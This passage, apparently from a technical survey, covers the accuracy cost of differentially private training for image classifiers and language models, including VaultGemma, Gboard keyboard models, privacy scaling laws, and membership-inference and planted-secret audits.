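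Tramèr and Boneh found that handcrafted features help because models that use them learn faster. DP-SGD has to take small steps so that the noise averages out. With small steps, the deep network and the model with handcrafted features both learned about as well with noise as without it, but the model with handcrafted features got much further in the same number of steps. The privacy budget limits the number of steps, so the deep network had to stop while it was still learning basic features. The advantage did not come from having fewer parameters for DP-SGD to add noise to. On MNIST, their linear classifier had more parameters than the convolutional network it beat (40,000 against 26,000), and shrinking the CIFAR-10 network to about the classifier's size hardly changed its accuracy.

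More data allows more training steps because each image enters a given batch less often. To measure how much more data the deep network needed, Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 similar photographs to CIFAR-10. At ε = 3 and δ = 1/(2N), where N is the number of images, the network needed roughly ten times the original data to outperform the handcrafted features. They regarded this as a serious obstacle in medicine, where data can't be collected at internet scale.

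### What better training gained at the same budget

Less than two years later, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) showed in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that the tenfold increase in data was unnecessary. They trained a 40-layer network on the original 50,000 images and reached 70.7% accuracy at ε = 3, slightly better than the handcrafted features. Earlier deep networks had needed more data because of how they were trained, not because of differential privacy.

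They added one change at a time at ε = 8 and measured accuracy on images they had held back from the training set.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 images instead of 256 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaging the parameters over training steps | 79.7% |

Deep networks usually rescale their internal signals using statistics from the whole batch. This mixes information between examples, so clipping can no longer limit each example's influence. Group normalisation rescales the signals separately for each image, and weight standardisation rescales the filters themselves. De and colleagues also made 16 versions of each image by random cropping and mirroring, averaged their gradients and clipped the average. Each image still moves the model by no more than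 the clipping length, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Using one altered copy per image, the usual practice, had made private training worse because it makes the gradients more variable.

The guarantee is the same in every row, so at least 29 points of the first network's loss were avoidable. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the first network's usual normalisation had been removed without a replacement. The best earlier result, 71.7% at ε = 7.5, is a fairer baseline. De and colleagues reached 81.4% at ε = 8 on the official test images. Networks of the same design exceed 95% without privacy, so the unavoidable loss relative to them at this budget is at most about 14 points. Another group soon combined these techniques with its own form of normalisation and reached 82.5%.

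Some of the gain came from prior knowledge about images rather than from more efficient use of the private ones. Mirrored copies build in the fact that a cat is still a cat whichever way it faces, which the network would otherwise have to learn from noisy gradients. Handcrafted filters also build in knowledge about images. Privacy makes it harder to learn from data, so knowledge built in beforehand helps more than it does in ordinary training.

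Progress has been slower at strict budgets. At ε = 1 the deep network reached 56.8%, below the 60.3% that handcrafted features had achieved. De and colleagues also found that the best network depth increases with ε.

### ImageNet and the current records

ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images, is harder. Before De and colleagues, the best accuracy for a private network without extra data was 6.9%, at ε = 13.2. They raised this to 32.4% at ε = 8 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, although they had enough computing power to try only a few settings. In *TAN Without a Burn*, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022) found better settings by using the fact that, unless the noise multiplier is too small, ε depends only on the total amount of noise over the whole run. From this they derived rules for testing settings with less than a hundredth of the computation, and reached 39.2% at ε = 8. In 2023 Xinyu Tang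 and colleagues raised this to 39.4%. The best non-private network trained only on ImageNet reaches at least 86.7%.

The record has hardly moved since. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) still cites 39.2% as the best earlier result and scores slightly below it. Other recent methods improve on weaker baselines. *DiSK* (2024) uses a filter to combine noisy gradients from successive steps, which raised the accuracy of De and colleagues' method by 3.3 points, to 36.9%. Shanmugam and colleagues improved on plain DP-SGD by changing only how the optimiser processes the noisy gradients, but their best result on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 was 50.3%, far below the 73.5% that De and colleagues had reached. These gains show that plain DP-SGD still wastes part of its privacy budget.

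In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) report that the method of Tang and colleagues still has the best CIFAR-10 result without public data. This method pretrains the network on images generated by random processes, so the first features don't come from anyone's data. A high score in a new paper may reflect a weaker privacy guarantee. In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) report 88.2% accuracy at ε = 4 and 83.0% at ε = 1 without extra data, but they protect only the images and treat the labels as public. The stated ε may also not hold for the trained network, because their method adds noise to the output probabilities, while the gradient depends on the image through the earlier layers as well.

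On ImageNet, private training at ε = 8 is still 47 points less accurate than ordinary training. Memorisation probably explains little of that gap, since ordinary networks lost only 3.4 points when Feldman and Zhang removed the most memorised third of ImageNet. The rest must come from other effects of privacy, inefficient training or limited computing power, but the benchmark alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

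### What public pretraining supplies

Public pretraining, in which a network learns from public data first and then privately from the sensitive data, has raised accuracy far more than any change to the algorithm. Abadi and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as public data and reached 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. Tramèr and Boneh used features from a network trained on the same public data and reached 80.0% at the same ε, compared with 84% without privacy. With features learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, they reached 92.7% privately and 95% without privacy.

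De and colleagues measured the effect at several privacy budgets. In the last column, the public data are JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of 4 billion labelled images, and δ is 8 × 10⁻⁷.

| ε | CIFAR-10, no public data | CIFAR-10 after ImageNet | CIFAR-100 after ImageNet | ImageNet after JFT-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% | 70.3% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 95.4% | 74.7% | 85.6% |
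| 4 | 73.5% | 96.1% | 79.2% | 86.0% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% | 81.8% | 86.7% |
| No privacy | over 95% | not reported | not reported | 88.5% |

Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 25 points without public data, but by only 2 points after public pretraining. On CIFAR-100, accuracy still drops by more than 11 points after pretraining, probably because each class has only 500 images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. With a newer pretrained network, *DP-MicroAdam* reached 83.6% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8.

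Pretraining helps because the network already has useful features when private training begins. Often it only has to learn how to combine them, which takes fewer steps and needs accurate gradients in fewer directions. For the ImageNet results above, De and colleagues trained only the last layer. Some methods don't run DP-SGD on the original images at all. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) represents images by features from a public model, generates private synthetic versions of those features, and trains a two-layer network on them. It reports higher CIFAR-10 accuracy than earlier private methods.

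Good features also make rare cases easier to guess, which changes the limit derived from the long-tail model. Under the Gaussian guarantee of DP-SGD at ε = 1, a singleton's own record can raise the chance of predicting its label from 10% to at most 16%, so the private model gets at least 84% of such singletons wrong. If pretraining has already raised the chance to 90%, the record can raise it to 94% under the same guarantee, and the model may get only 6% wrong.

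Text models show the same pattern. DistilRoBERTa lost only about 2 points when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it privately on film reviews at ε = 8. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report in *Position* that others have privately fine-tuned larger language models, such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, with strong results.

### Is the public data really public?

Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless object to describing such models as private. The guarantee does not cover the pretraining data, which often come from the web, where people post information for a particular purpose or others post it without their knowledge. GPT-2 can complete the phone number of a man, "Peter W.", who had included it in a document sent to the government. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertise the result as privacy-preserving, and the model could still output his number. GPT-2's training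 data also included a long private chat about politics that someone had put online, probably without the participants' knowledge.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can add to the harm done by publishing information, because it can spread obscure information much more widely. Similarly, someone who collects and reposts a person's scattered details does harm even if each was already online. Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that companies could successfully explain to the public which data the guarantee covers, since people already find differential privacy hard to understand when it covers all the data. They suggest pretraining on carefully selected sources, or on data that people have agreed to share, but it was an open question whether this would give equally good features. Handcrafted filters and randomly generated pictures avoid the problem but give lower accuracy.

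Their second objection, which is more relevant to how much accuracy private training loses, is that CIFAR-10 scores after public pretraining mostly reflect the pretraining and reveal very little about private learning. All ten CIFAR-10 classes are also in ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet can already recognise them and only has to adjust to smaller pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without any training on it. Its privacy budget for CIFAR-10 is therefore zero, yet it nearly matches the 96.7% that De and colleagues reached at ε = 8.

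Whether real sensitive tasks are like this is an empirical question. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two worlds. In "Transfermania", public data represent sensitive tasks well, and pretraining nearly solves the problem. In "Privacyland", sensitive data are unlike anything on the web, and pretraining helps little. As evidence for Privacyland, they cite a large web-trained model that scored only 59.6% on a set of medical images, slightly better than guessing.

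### Tests on medical images

Berrada and colleagues replied with the chest X-ray experiment, in which a pretrained private network came within 2 points of the non-private one at ε = 8. Tramèr and colleagues accepted this as evidence for Transfermania, but pointed out that it is hard to tell how much the pretraining contributed without a private network trained from scratch for comparison.

Mokhtari, Tramèr, Kamath and colleagues later made that comparison on other medical datasets, including EyePACS, where the task is to grade damage from diabetes in photographs of retinas. The scores are AUC, for which guessing gives 50%.

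| Model on EyePACS | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet from scratch | none | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Handcrafted features and a small network | none | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Wide-ResNet, all layers fine-tuned | ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Pretraining on everyday photographs from ImageNet added 23 points at ε = 8, although ImageNet contains almost no information about grading retinas. A large web-trained model that had seen no EyePACS images scored 50.7%, so the fine-tuned network must have learned the grades from the private data. This is better evidence than the CIFAR-10 results that general features make private learning easier. Pretraining helped the non-private network almost as much, so not all of the gain comes from reducing the accuracy lost to privacy.

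The benefit of pretraining nearly disappeared on CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays. At ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a small network on handcrafted features reached 82.2%, and a linear classifier on features learned from 2 billion web images reached 82.0%. CheXpert has about six times as many training images as EyePACS, which may be why pretraining helped less. Fine-tuning the whole pretrained model might have helped. Neither dataset fits Transfermania or Privacyland neatly, and a mismatch between public and private data can make pretraining less useful, as Xu and Chen found with rotated images.

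The stated budgets also make patients' privacy look stronger than it is, because they apply to single images. CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays from 64,540 people, or about 3.5 each, so by group privacy an ε of 8 per image becomes about 28 for an average patient.

Tramèr and colleagues' third objection is about the privacy of people who use the finished model. The best pretrained models were too large to run on a phone, so users had to send private data to a company's server. A smaller model might protect users better, even if it protected the training data less. Small models have since improved considerably, which weakens this objection.

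### The cost of choosing settings

Nearly all of these figures leave out part of the privacy loss. A developer finds good settings by training many private models and keeping the best, and every trial uses the private data again. If each of 100 trials satisfies ε = 1, publishing all of them would give a total ε of about 15 under the Gaussian guarantee. Publishing only the best model reveals much less, and Tramèr and Boneh note that a developer can search privately with a small additional privacy loss. But neither they nor De and colleagues count the search towards ε. Tramèr and Boneh argue that nobody could count all of it, since even the choice of architecture and the range of settings to try reflect years of earlier experiments on the same images.

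Comparisons between methods remain fair if each gets a similar search, as in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments. But they don't show what accuracy a developer could expect on new private data. Tramèr and Boneh reported how much CIFAR-10 results varied across settings at ε = 3.

| Model | Worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 39.4% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Handcrafted features and a linear classifier | 59.5% | 65.4% | 67.0% |

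The convolutional network loses about 7 points of accuracy with typical settings instead of the best ones, while the linear classifier loses less than 2. The worst linear classifier still beats the best convolutional network, so simple models have an additional advantage when the developer can run only a few trials.

Copying settings from a public benchmark avoids the privacy loss from tuning on private data, but the settings may not work on another dataset. Mokhtari and colleagues tried the techniques of De and colleagues in the same order at ε = 3, keeping each one only if it helped. On EyePACS, normalisation raised the AUC of a small network on handcrafted features from 57.1% to 66.4%, and the other techniques together added only 0.3 points. Training on several altered copies of each image, which had gained De and colleagues 7 points on CIFAR-10, usually helped on CheXpert but usually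 hurt on EyePACS.

Computing time also limits the search. De and colleagues found that one DP-SGD update took about nine times as long as an ordinary one for their ImageNet network, and private training also needed more passes through the data. The scaling rules of Sander and colleagues let each trial run with much less computation, but a trial on the private data still reveals something about that data.

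## Full-scale runs: scaling laws, VaultGemma and keyboard models

A full-scale language model costs so much to train that engineers may get only one attempt. They plan it with a scaling law, which predicts the loss of a large run from the results of many smaller ones. The usual scaling laws do not work for private training because they leave out the noise. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops laws that include it.

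### Predicting the loss of a private run

McKenna and colleagues used BERT, a family of language models that learn by filling in hidden words, in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Training a model for every combination of ε, dataset size and batch size would have been far too expensive. They assumed instead that these three affect learning only through the noise-batch ratio, so they could separate the training from the privacy accounting:

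1. Train each model for 128,000 steps at 18 different noise-batch ratios, and also without noise, recording the loss along the way.
2. Smooth the results and interpolate between them to predict the loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio.
3. For a planned run, calculate the noise-batch ratio that its ε, dataset size, batch size and number of steps require.
4. Look up the predicted loss, repeat this for other runs that need the same amount of compute, and choose the best.

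The amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations, is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed.

With 100 million contributors and 10²² operations, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ for ordinary training. The usual recommendation without privacy is 20 training tokens per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10 the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000. A private run needs very large batches to average out the noise, and a smaller model leaves more compute for them.

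Experimenters who add DP-SGD but keep their usual settings will therefore overestimate how much privacy reduces accuracy. McKenna and colleagues compared several ways to allocate 10¹⁹ operations when training on data from 10 million people. A 335-million-parameter model with batches of about 1,300, close to what ordinary scaling laws recommend, did very badly at most privacy budgets. The best private settings needed only a fifth of the compute to match the best of the three standard configurations they tried.

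Even with a privacy budget as loose as ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per parameter followed a pattern closer to that at ε = 1 than to that of non-private training. At a fixed batch size, each further increase in ε reduces the noise by less, so developers also need to increase the batch size to get much benefit.

### When more compute stops helping

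More compute keeps lowering the loss in ordinary training, but in private training it eventually stops helping unless the developer also has more data or a larger privacy budget. With ε = 1, compute stops helping at about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations for a million contributors and 5 × 10²¹ for 100 million.

Larger batches reduce the noise-batch ratio only up to roughly N√(ε/T) examples, for N contributors and T steps. Beyond that size, the noise multiplier has to grow almost in proportion to the batch. The developer can still use extra compute to train for more steps, but this also requires more noise.

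The next table gives the lowest loss that McKenna and colleagues predict at the point where extra compute stops helping. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gives the correct hidden token a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 1.2 means about 30%.

| Contributors | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
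| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Increasing the number of contributors tenfold lowers the loss about as much as raising ε from 4 to 64. For example, 10 million people at ε = 64 and 100 million at ε = 4 both give a loss of 1.66. This matches the Gaussian analysis, in which the privacy parameter μ is about ten times as large at ε = 64 as at ε = 4.

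With a billion contributors, the privacy budget hardly matters from ε = 4 upwards. This suggests that enough data can make up for nearly all the average accuracy lost to privacy, at least for models of about 330 million parameters, the size of the best model in that row. The figures do not show how much privacy would limit a much larger model. Average loss is also a poor measure of performance on rare facts.

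McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well at ε of about 10 would take data from about a billion people and 10²³ operations. Such a model would be slightly larger than any they trained. Their table of best settings also lists a smaller model for a billion contributors, although they found that a wide range of sizes often gave nearly the same loss.

The predictions are less certain because the experiments never used the same text twice, while the best settings for 100 million contributors at ε = 1 use each contributor about 130 times. The predictions therefore apply best when each person can supply new text every time.

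The other assumption is that batch size matters only through the noise-batch ratio. McKenna and colleagues checked this on the smallest model and, at the same ratio, got a loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. They could not explain the difference, but losses varied little among batches of 2,048 or more.

### VaultGemma

Google used this approach to plan VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025. It trained each test configuration at seven learning rates to estimate the best rate, then refitted the scaling law. According to *VaultGemma*, the final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence that the method works at a billion parameters, though it does not confirm the exact figures for BERT.

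VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, so it processed 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. This is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, within the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. The run took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, enough to train an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

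A billion-parameter model was feasible at ε = 2 partly because each sequence counted as a separate record. The dataset contained about 13 billion sequences, far more than the billion contributors in McKenna and colleagues' estimate. If Google had protected each person's entire contribution, there would have been far fewer records.

VaultGemma probably lost some accuracy because its compute budget was limited. The rough formula above implies that, under the same privacy guarantee, larger batches would have kept reducing the noise-batch ratio up to about 57 million sequences, over 100 times the batch size Google used.

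The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
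| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

GPT-2's score on ARC-Challenge is surprisingly high, since it beats Gemma 3, so it may come from a different scoring method.

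### Does memorisation explain the gap on factual questions?

The largest difference is on TriviaQA, where VaultGemma answers 11% of the questions correctly and Gemma 3 answers 40%. One would expect this if private training mainly prevents a model from memorising rare facts. The gaps are smaller on questions about social situations and everyday tasks, which depend more on patterns that recur across many texts.

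However, the comparison is misleading because a model can get many of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing. VaultGemma keeps 28% of Gemma 3's advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, 39% on HellaSwag and only 11% on ARC-Challenge. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge do not mainly test recall of rare facts, so VaultGemma is weaker in general, not only at recalling such facts.

Gemma 3 also had different training data and a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, which makes it a better comparison in that respect, but it has about twice as many parameters.

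Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, compared all four models on factual accuracy. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Another language model then split the text into claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the percentage of claims that the real article supported.

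| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent articles on AI | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Recent articles on science | 39.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma was less accurate than Gemma 2 on all three sets, so different training data cannot explain the whole gap. The difference in size probably matters little here, since Gemma 3 1B did about as well as Gemma 2 2B. On science, VaultGemma was no better than GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI trained before the articles existed. However, in a related experiment, the automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about whether an article supported a claim.

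The gaps are also much smaller than on TriviaQA. A model can write some true sentences about a topic from general knowledge, but a trivia question usually has one specific answer.

### How often a fact has to appear

Google explains in its announcement of VaultGemma that differential privacy essentially prevents the model from learning a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but that the model can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

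Group privacy sets a minimum on how many training sequences must contain a fact for the model to learn it. Suppose a model trained without the fact would choose the right answer with probability 1 in 1,000. At ε = 2, three sequences containing the fact can raise this to at most 40%, so the model needs at least four to be right more often than not. If the initial probability is one in a million, it needs at least seven.

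The noise in VaultGemma's training was more restrictive than these figures suggest. Under a normal approximation to the total privacy loss, raising the chance from 1 in 1,000 to one half would take at least about 65 sequences. A method whose privacy loss came closer to the limit set by the stated guarantee might therefore learn some facts that VaultGemma could not, but it would protect them less.

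Many TriviaQA answers are well-known names, which probably appear in far more than 65 of the 13 billion sequences. For those answers, a limited compute budget and inefficient training are more likely explanations than a strict limit on memorisation. To test this, researchers would have to count how often each answer appears in VaultGemma's training data and compare the models separately on rare and common facts.

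In a small experiment with GPT-2, Ramesh and colleagues invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated each one between 1 and 60 times in every pass through the data. After 15 passes without noise, the pretrained model had learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none.

The privacy guarantee at ε = 13 is too weak to have prevented learning. At that budget, a single example can multiply the probability of an answer by more than 400,000, and these facts appeared up to 60 times per pass. DP-SGD probably failed because there was too little data. The facts made up only 580 examples per pass, so noise could easily overwhelm their gradients. The number of repetitions would be different in a run with batches of half a million.

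They found a clearer sign of a loss specific to facts when they fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The privacy unit was a 512-token sequence.

| Training | Supported claims about AI | Supported claims about science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
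| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on AI topics by 4.8 percentage points, while private fine-tuning at ε = 16 improved it by only 0.9. Yet on many of the science topics, the private model predicted the words of the real articles better on average than the non-private one. A developer who measured only average word prediction could miss the loss of factual accuracy.

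Private fine-tuning had little effect on facts that GPT-J had already learned in pretraining. On the new articles, the private models spread their predictions over more possible words and sometimes gave wrong words more probability than the right ones. When they had failed to learn a fact, they often generated a false one rather than leaving it out.

### What the sequence-level guarantee leaves out

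Google's engineers tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. They took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact matches and none that differed by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model showed some memorisation in the same test, including the models whose architecture and recipe VaultGemma shares.

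This is good evidence that VaultGemma rarely reproduces typical training text. But a random sample contains mostly passages that appear once or a few times, which even ordinary models seldom reproduce.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested more difficult cases in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They chose about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. The first 50 tokens of each passage have only one continuation in the collection.

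| Model | Exact continuation in one attempt | Exact continuation in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | not reported |

VaultGemma reproduced about 30% fewer passages than Gemma 2, but far more than would be expected from Google's test. In one case it produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a long, random-looking code that it could not have completed by chance.

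These results are consistent with the privacy guarantee, which covers each copy of a sequence separately and weakens quickly as the number of copies grows. Under the group privacy rule, δ rises above 1 at 11 copies, so the guarantee no longer limits what the model can reveal. Nobody outside Google can check how often these passages appeared in VaultGemma's training data, but text that repeats in the Pile is probably common elsewhere on the web.

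One person's information can also fill several sequences for reasons other than repetition. A document of 5,000 tokens takes up at least five sequences, and the sampling could draw it up to seven times, making 35 sequences. Someone's address might also appear in several different documents. Removing exact duplicates would not help with either problem.

Google acknowledges in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that protecting all of a user's data is better when the data can be matched to users. Most web text cannot be matched to users, because a page may have several authors and mention people who did not write it.

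Diwan and colleagues also prompted VaultGemma 200 times for contact details, using common first names. Two responses contained information that matched a real person. The researchers could not determine whether this information came from the training data, and two matches are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Larger private models

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly released language model trained entirely under differential privacy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) uses VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model. Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), but their privacy guarantee does not cover the pretraining data.

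Compute is one obstacle to larger models, and finding good settings is another. In ordinary training, developers can use the μP method to find a good learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a much wider one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows why this fails under differential privacy.

A layer's parameters and their gradient are each a matrix, or grid of numbers. The strongest effect of random noise in any one direction grows with the square root of the layer's width. The useful part of the clipped gradient is concentrated in a few directions, and its strength does not grow with width. If developers lower the learning rate in wider layers to keep the whole update the right size, they also shrink the useful part. In a layer 16 times as wide, the useful part of each update is then a quarter as large.

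Changing the learning rate can't fix this, because it scales the signal and the noise equally. Wang and colleagues add noise to the small model and adjust its clipping so that each layer has the same ratio of noise to signal as in the large model. The best learning rate for the small model is then also the best for the large one. In tests on models up to GPT-2, this matched or beat tuning each model separately and used much less compute. The method does not reduce the noise in the large model.

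### Keyboard models

Google also uses differential privacy to train the language models that correct typing errors and suggest words in Gboard, its Android keyboard. The privacy unit is everything a device contributes, which usually protects a person much better than VaultGemma's guarantee for a single sequence.

Google used to train these models by federated learning, in which phones computed gradients from their own data and sent them to a server. A phone could take part only when it was charging, on Wi-Fi and free to finish the work. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that Google announced in October 2026. Phones now encrypt their data and upload it once. Secure hardware on Google's servers decrypts the data only for programs that Google has already published, so outsiders can check how those programs protect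 privacy.

The new system uses data from more devices. When Google trained a Japanese model with the old system, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed over 38 days. The new system collected data from 17.8 million devices in about six days and used all of it.

The new schedule also spreads training more evenly across devices. This matters because the privacy loss depends on how many times a device takes part and how far apart those times are. For an English model after 5,000 rounds of training, the old schedule used some devices as many as eight times, with at least 561 rounds in between, while the new one used each device at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. This cut the noise multiplier needed for the same privacy guarantee by almost half, from 9.54 to 5.16.

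Google tested the new English model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same as with the previous model, while the privacy budget fell to about a third. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Daly and colleagues measure the privacy budget in zCDP instead of ε. zCDP grows with the square of the Gaussian parameter μ. The budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Under a standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε fell from about 8.3 to 4.7, less than a factor of two.

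The keyboard models so far have at most 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need graphics processors and faster communication between machines. Even with better hardware, the number of users would limit the useful size. For 10 million contributors and ε between 1 and 4, McKenna and colleagues' best models have only about 17 to 49 million parameters, although these figures are for BERT and may not carry over exactly to keyboard models.

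Both models in the live test were private, so the test does not measure how much accuracy either loses compared with ordinary training. Average typing speed could also hide worse suggestions for people who use unusual words, a problem Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found with Reddit posts.

Google staff can currently see which encrypted uploads each round of training uses, so random sampling does not reduce the calculated privacy budget. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding this information, which would lower the budget further without changing the model or adding noise.

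## Attacks and audits: what a given privacy budget still prevents

A stricter privacy budget did not slow typing on Google's keyboard, but it greatly lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 when there are no public data. Whether the stricter budget is worth that loss depends on which additional attacks it prevents.

### The limit on detecting a record

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record judges from the model whether that record was in the training data. Any such attack amounts to a set S of possible models for which the attacker answers "yes". The true-positive rate is the probability of a yes when the record was in the data, Pr[A(D) ∈ S]. The false-positive rate is the probability of a yes when it was not, Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]. Differential privacy holds for every set S, so

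true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

The limit matters most at low false-positive rates, because an attacker who often says "yes" wrongly learns little from a "yes". At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 0.74% for ε = 2. For ε = 8, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 3, so it sets no limit. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the "no" answers gives a limit of 99.97%, which barely constrains the attacker.

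As with rare labels, the Gaussian noise of DP-SGD protects better than this. The formula by Kulynych and colleagues also applies to membership inference, with the false-positive rate replacing the chance of guessing the label. The table uses a false-positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate, from ε and δ alone | Highest true-positive rate under the Gaussian guarantee |
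|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.8% |

At ε = 8, the best possible attack could therefore detect a given record in about one training run in 13. If the attacker initially gave even odds that the record was in the training set, a positive result would be correct almost 99% of the time. At ε = 2, the attack would detect the record in fewer than one run in 200, and a positive result would be correct at most 83% of the time.

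### Planted secrets

These are limits on an ideal attacker who knows every other record. To find out what a model actually leaks, testers plant made-up secrets in its training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the method for language models. The tester inserts a random secret into the training text, trains the model, and ranks the secret against all the others that could have been inserted, by the probability the model gives each. If the secret has rank r among |Y| candidates, its exposure is

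log₂|Y| − log₂ r.

For a random nine-digit number, the maximum exposure is about 30 bits. A model that has not memorised the number is equally likely to give it any rank, so its exposure is below 1 bit about half the time. In one test, the planted number ranked first, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit.

Memorisation of this kind was common even in small models. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network with about 600,000 parameters, far too small to store the whole text. Given the first few digits, the network completed the number. Neither stopping training early nor dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, prevented this. Only differentially private training removed the problem completely, but it made the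 model somewhat less useful.

A random number doesn't help a model predict other text, so the model can predict that text just as well without memorising the number. Carlini and colleagues found that two language models with nearly the same accuracy differed greatly in how strongly they had memorised a planted phrase.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that exposure can reveal a slight rise in a secret's probability even when the model never prints the secret. Google's memorisation test of VaultGemma checked only for exact or near-exact continuations, so it would have missed such a rise.

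### From attacks to audits

An audit converts the success of an attack into a lower bound on the real ε. Rearranging the inequality for membership inference gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ)/false-positive rate).

If an attack detects a planted example half the time with a 5% false positive rate, ε must be at least 2.3. If the developer promised ε = 1, there is a mistake in the proof or the software. If the developer promised ε = 8, either the training leaks less than the guarantee allows or a better attack exists.

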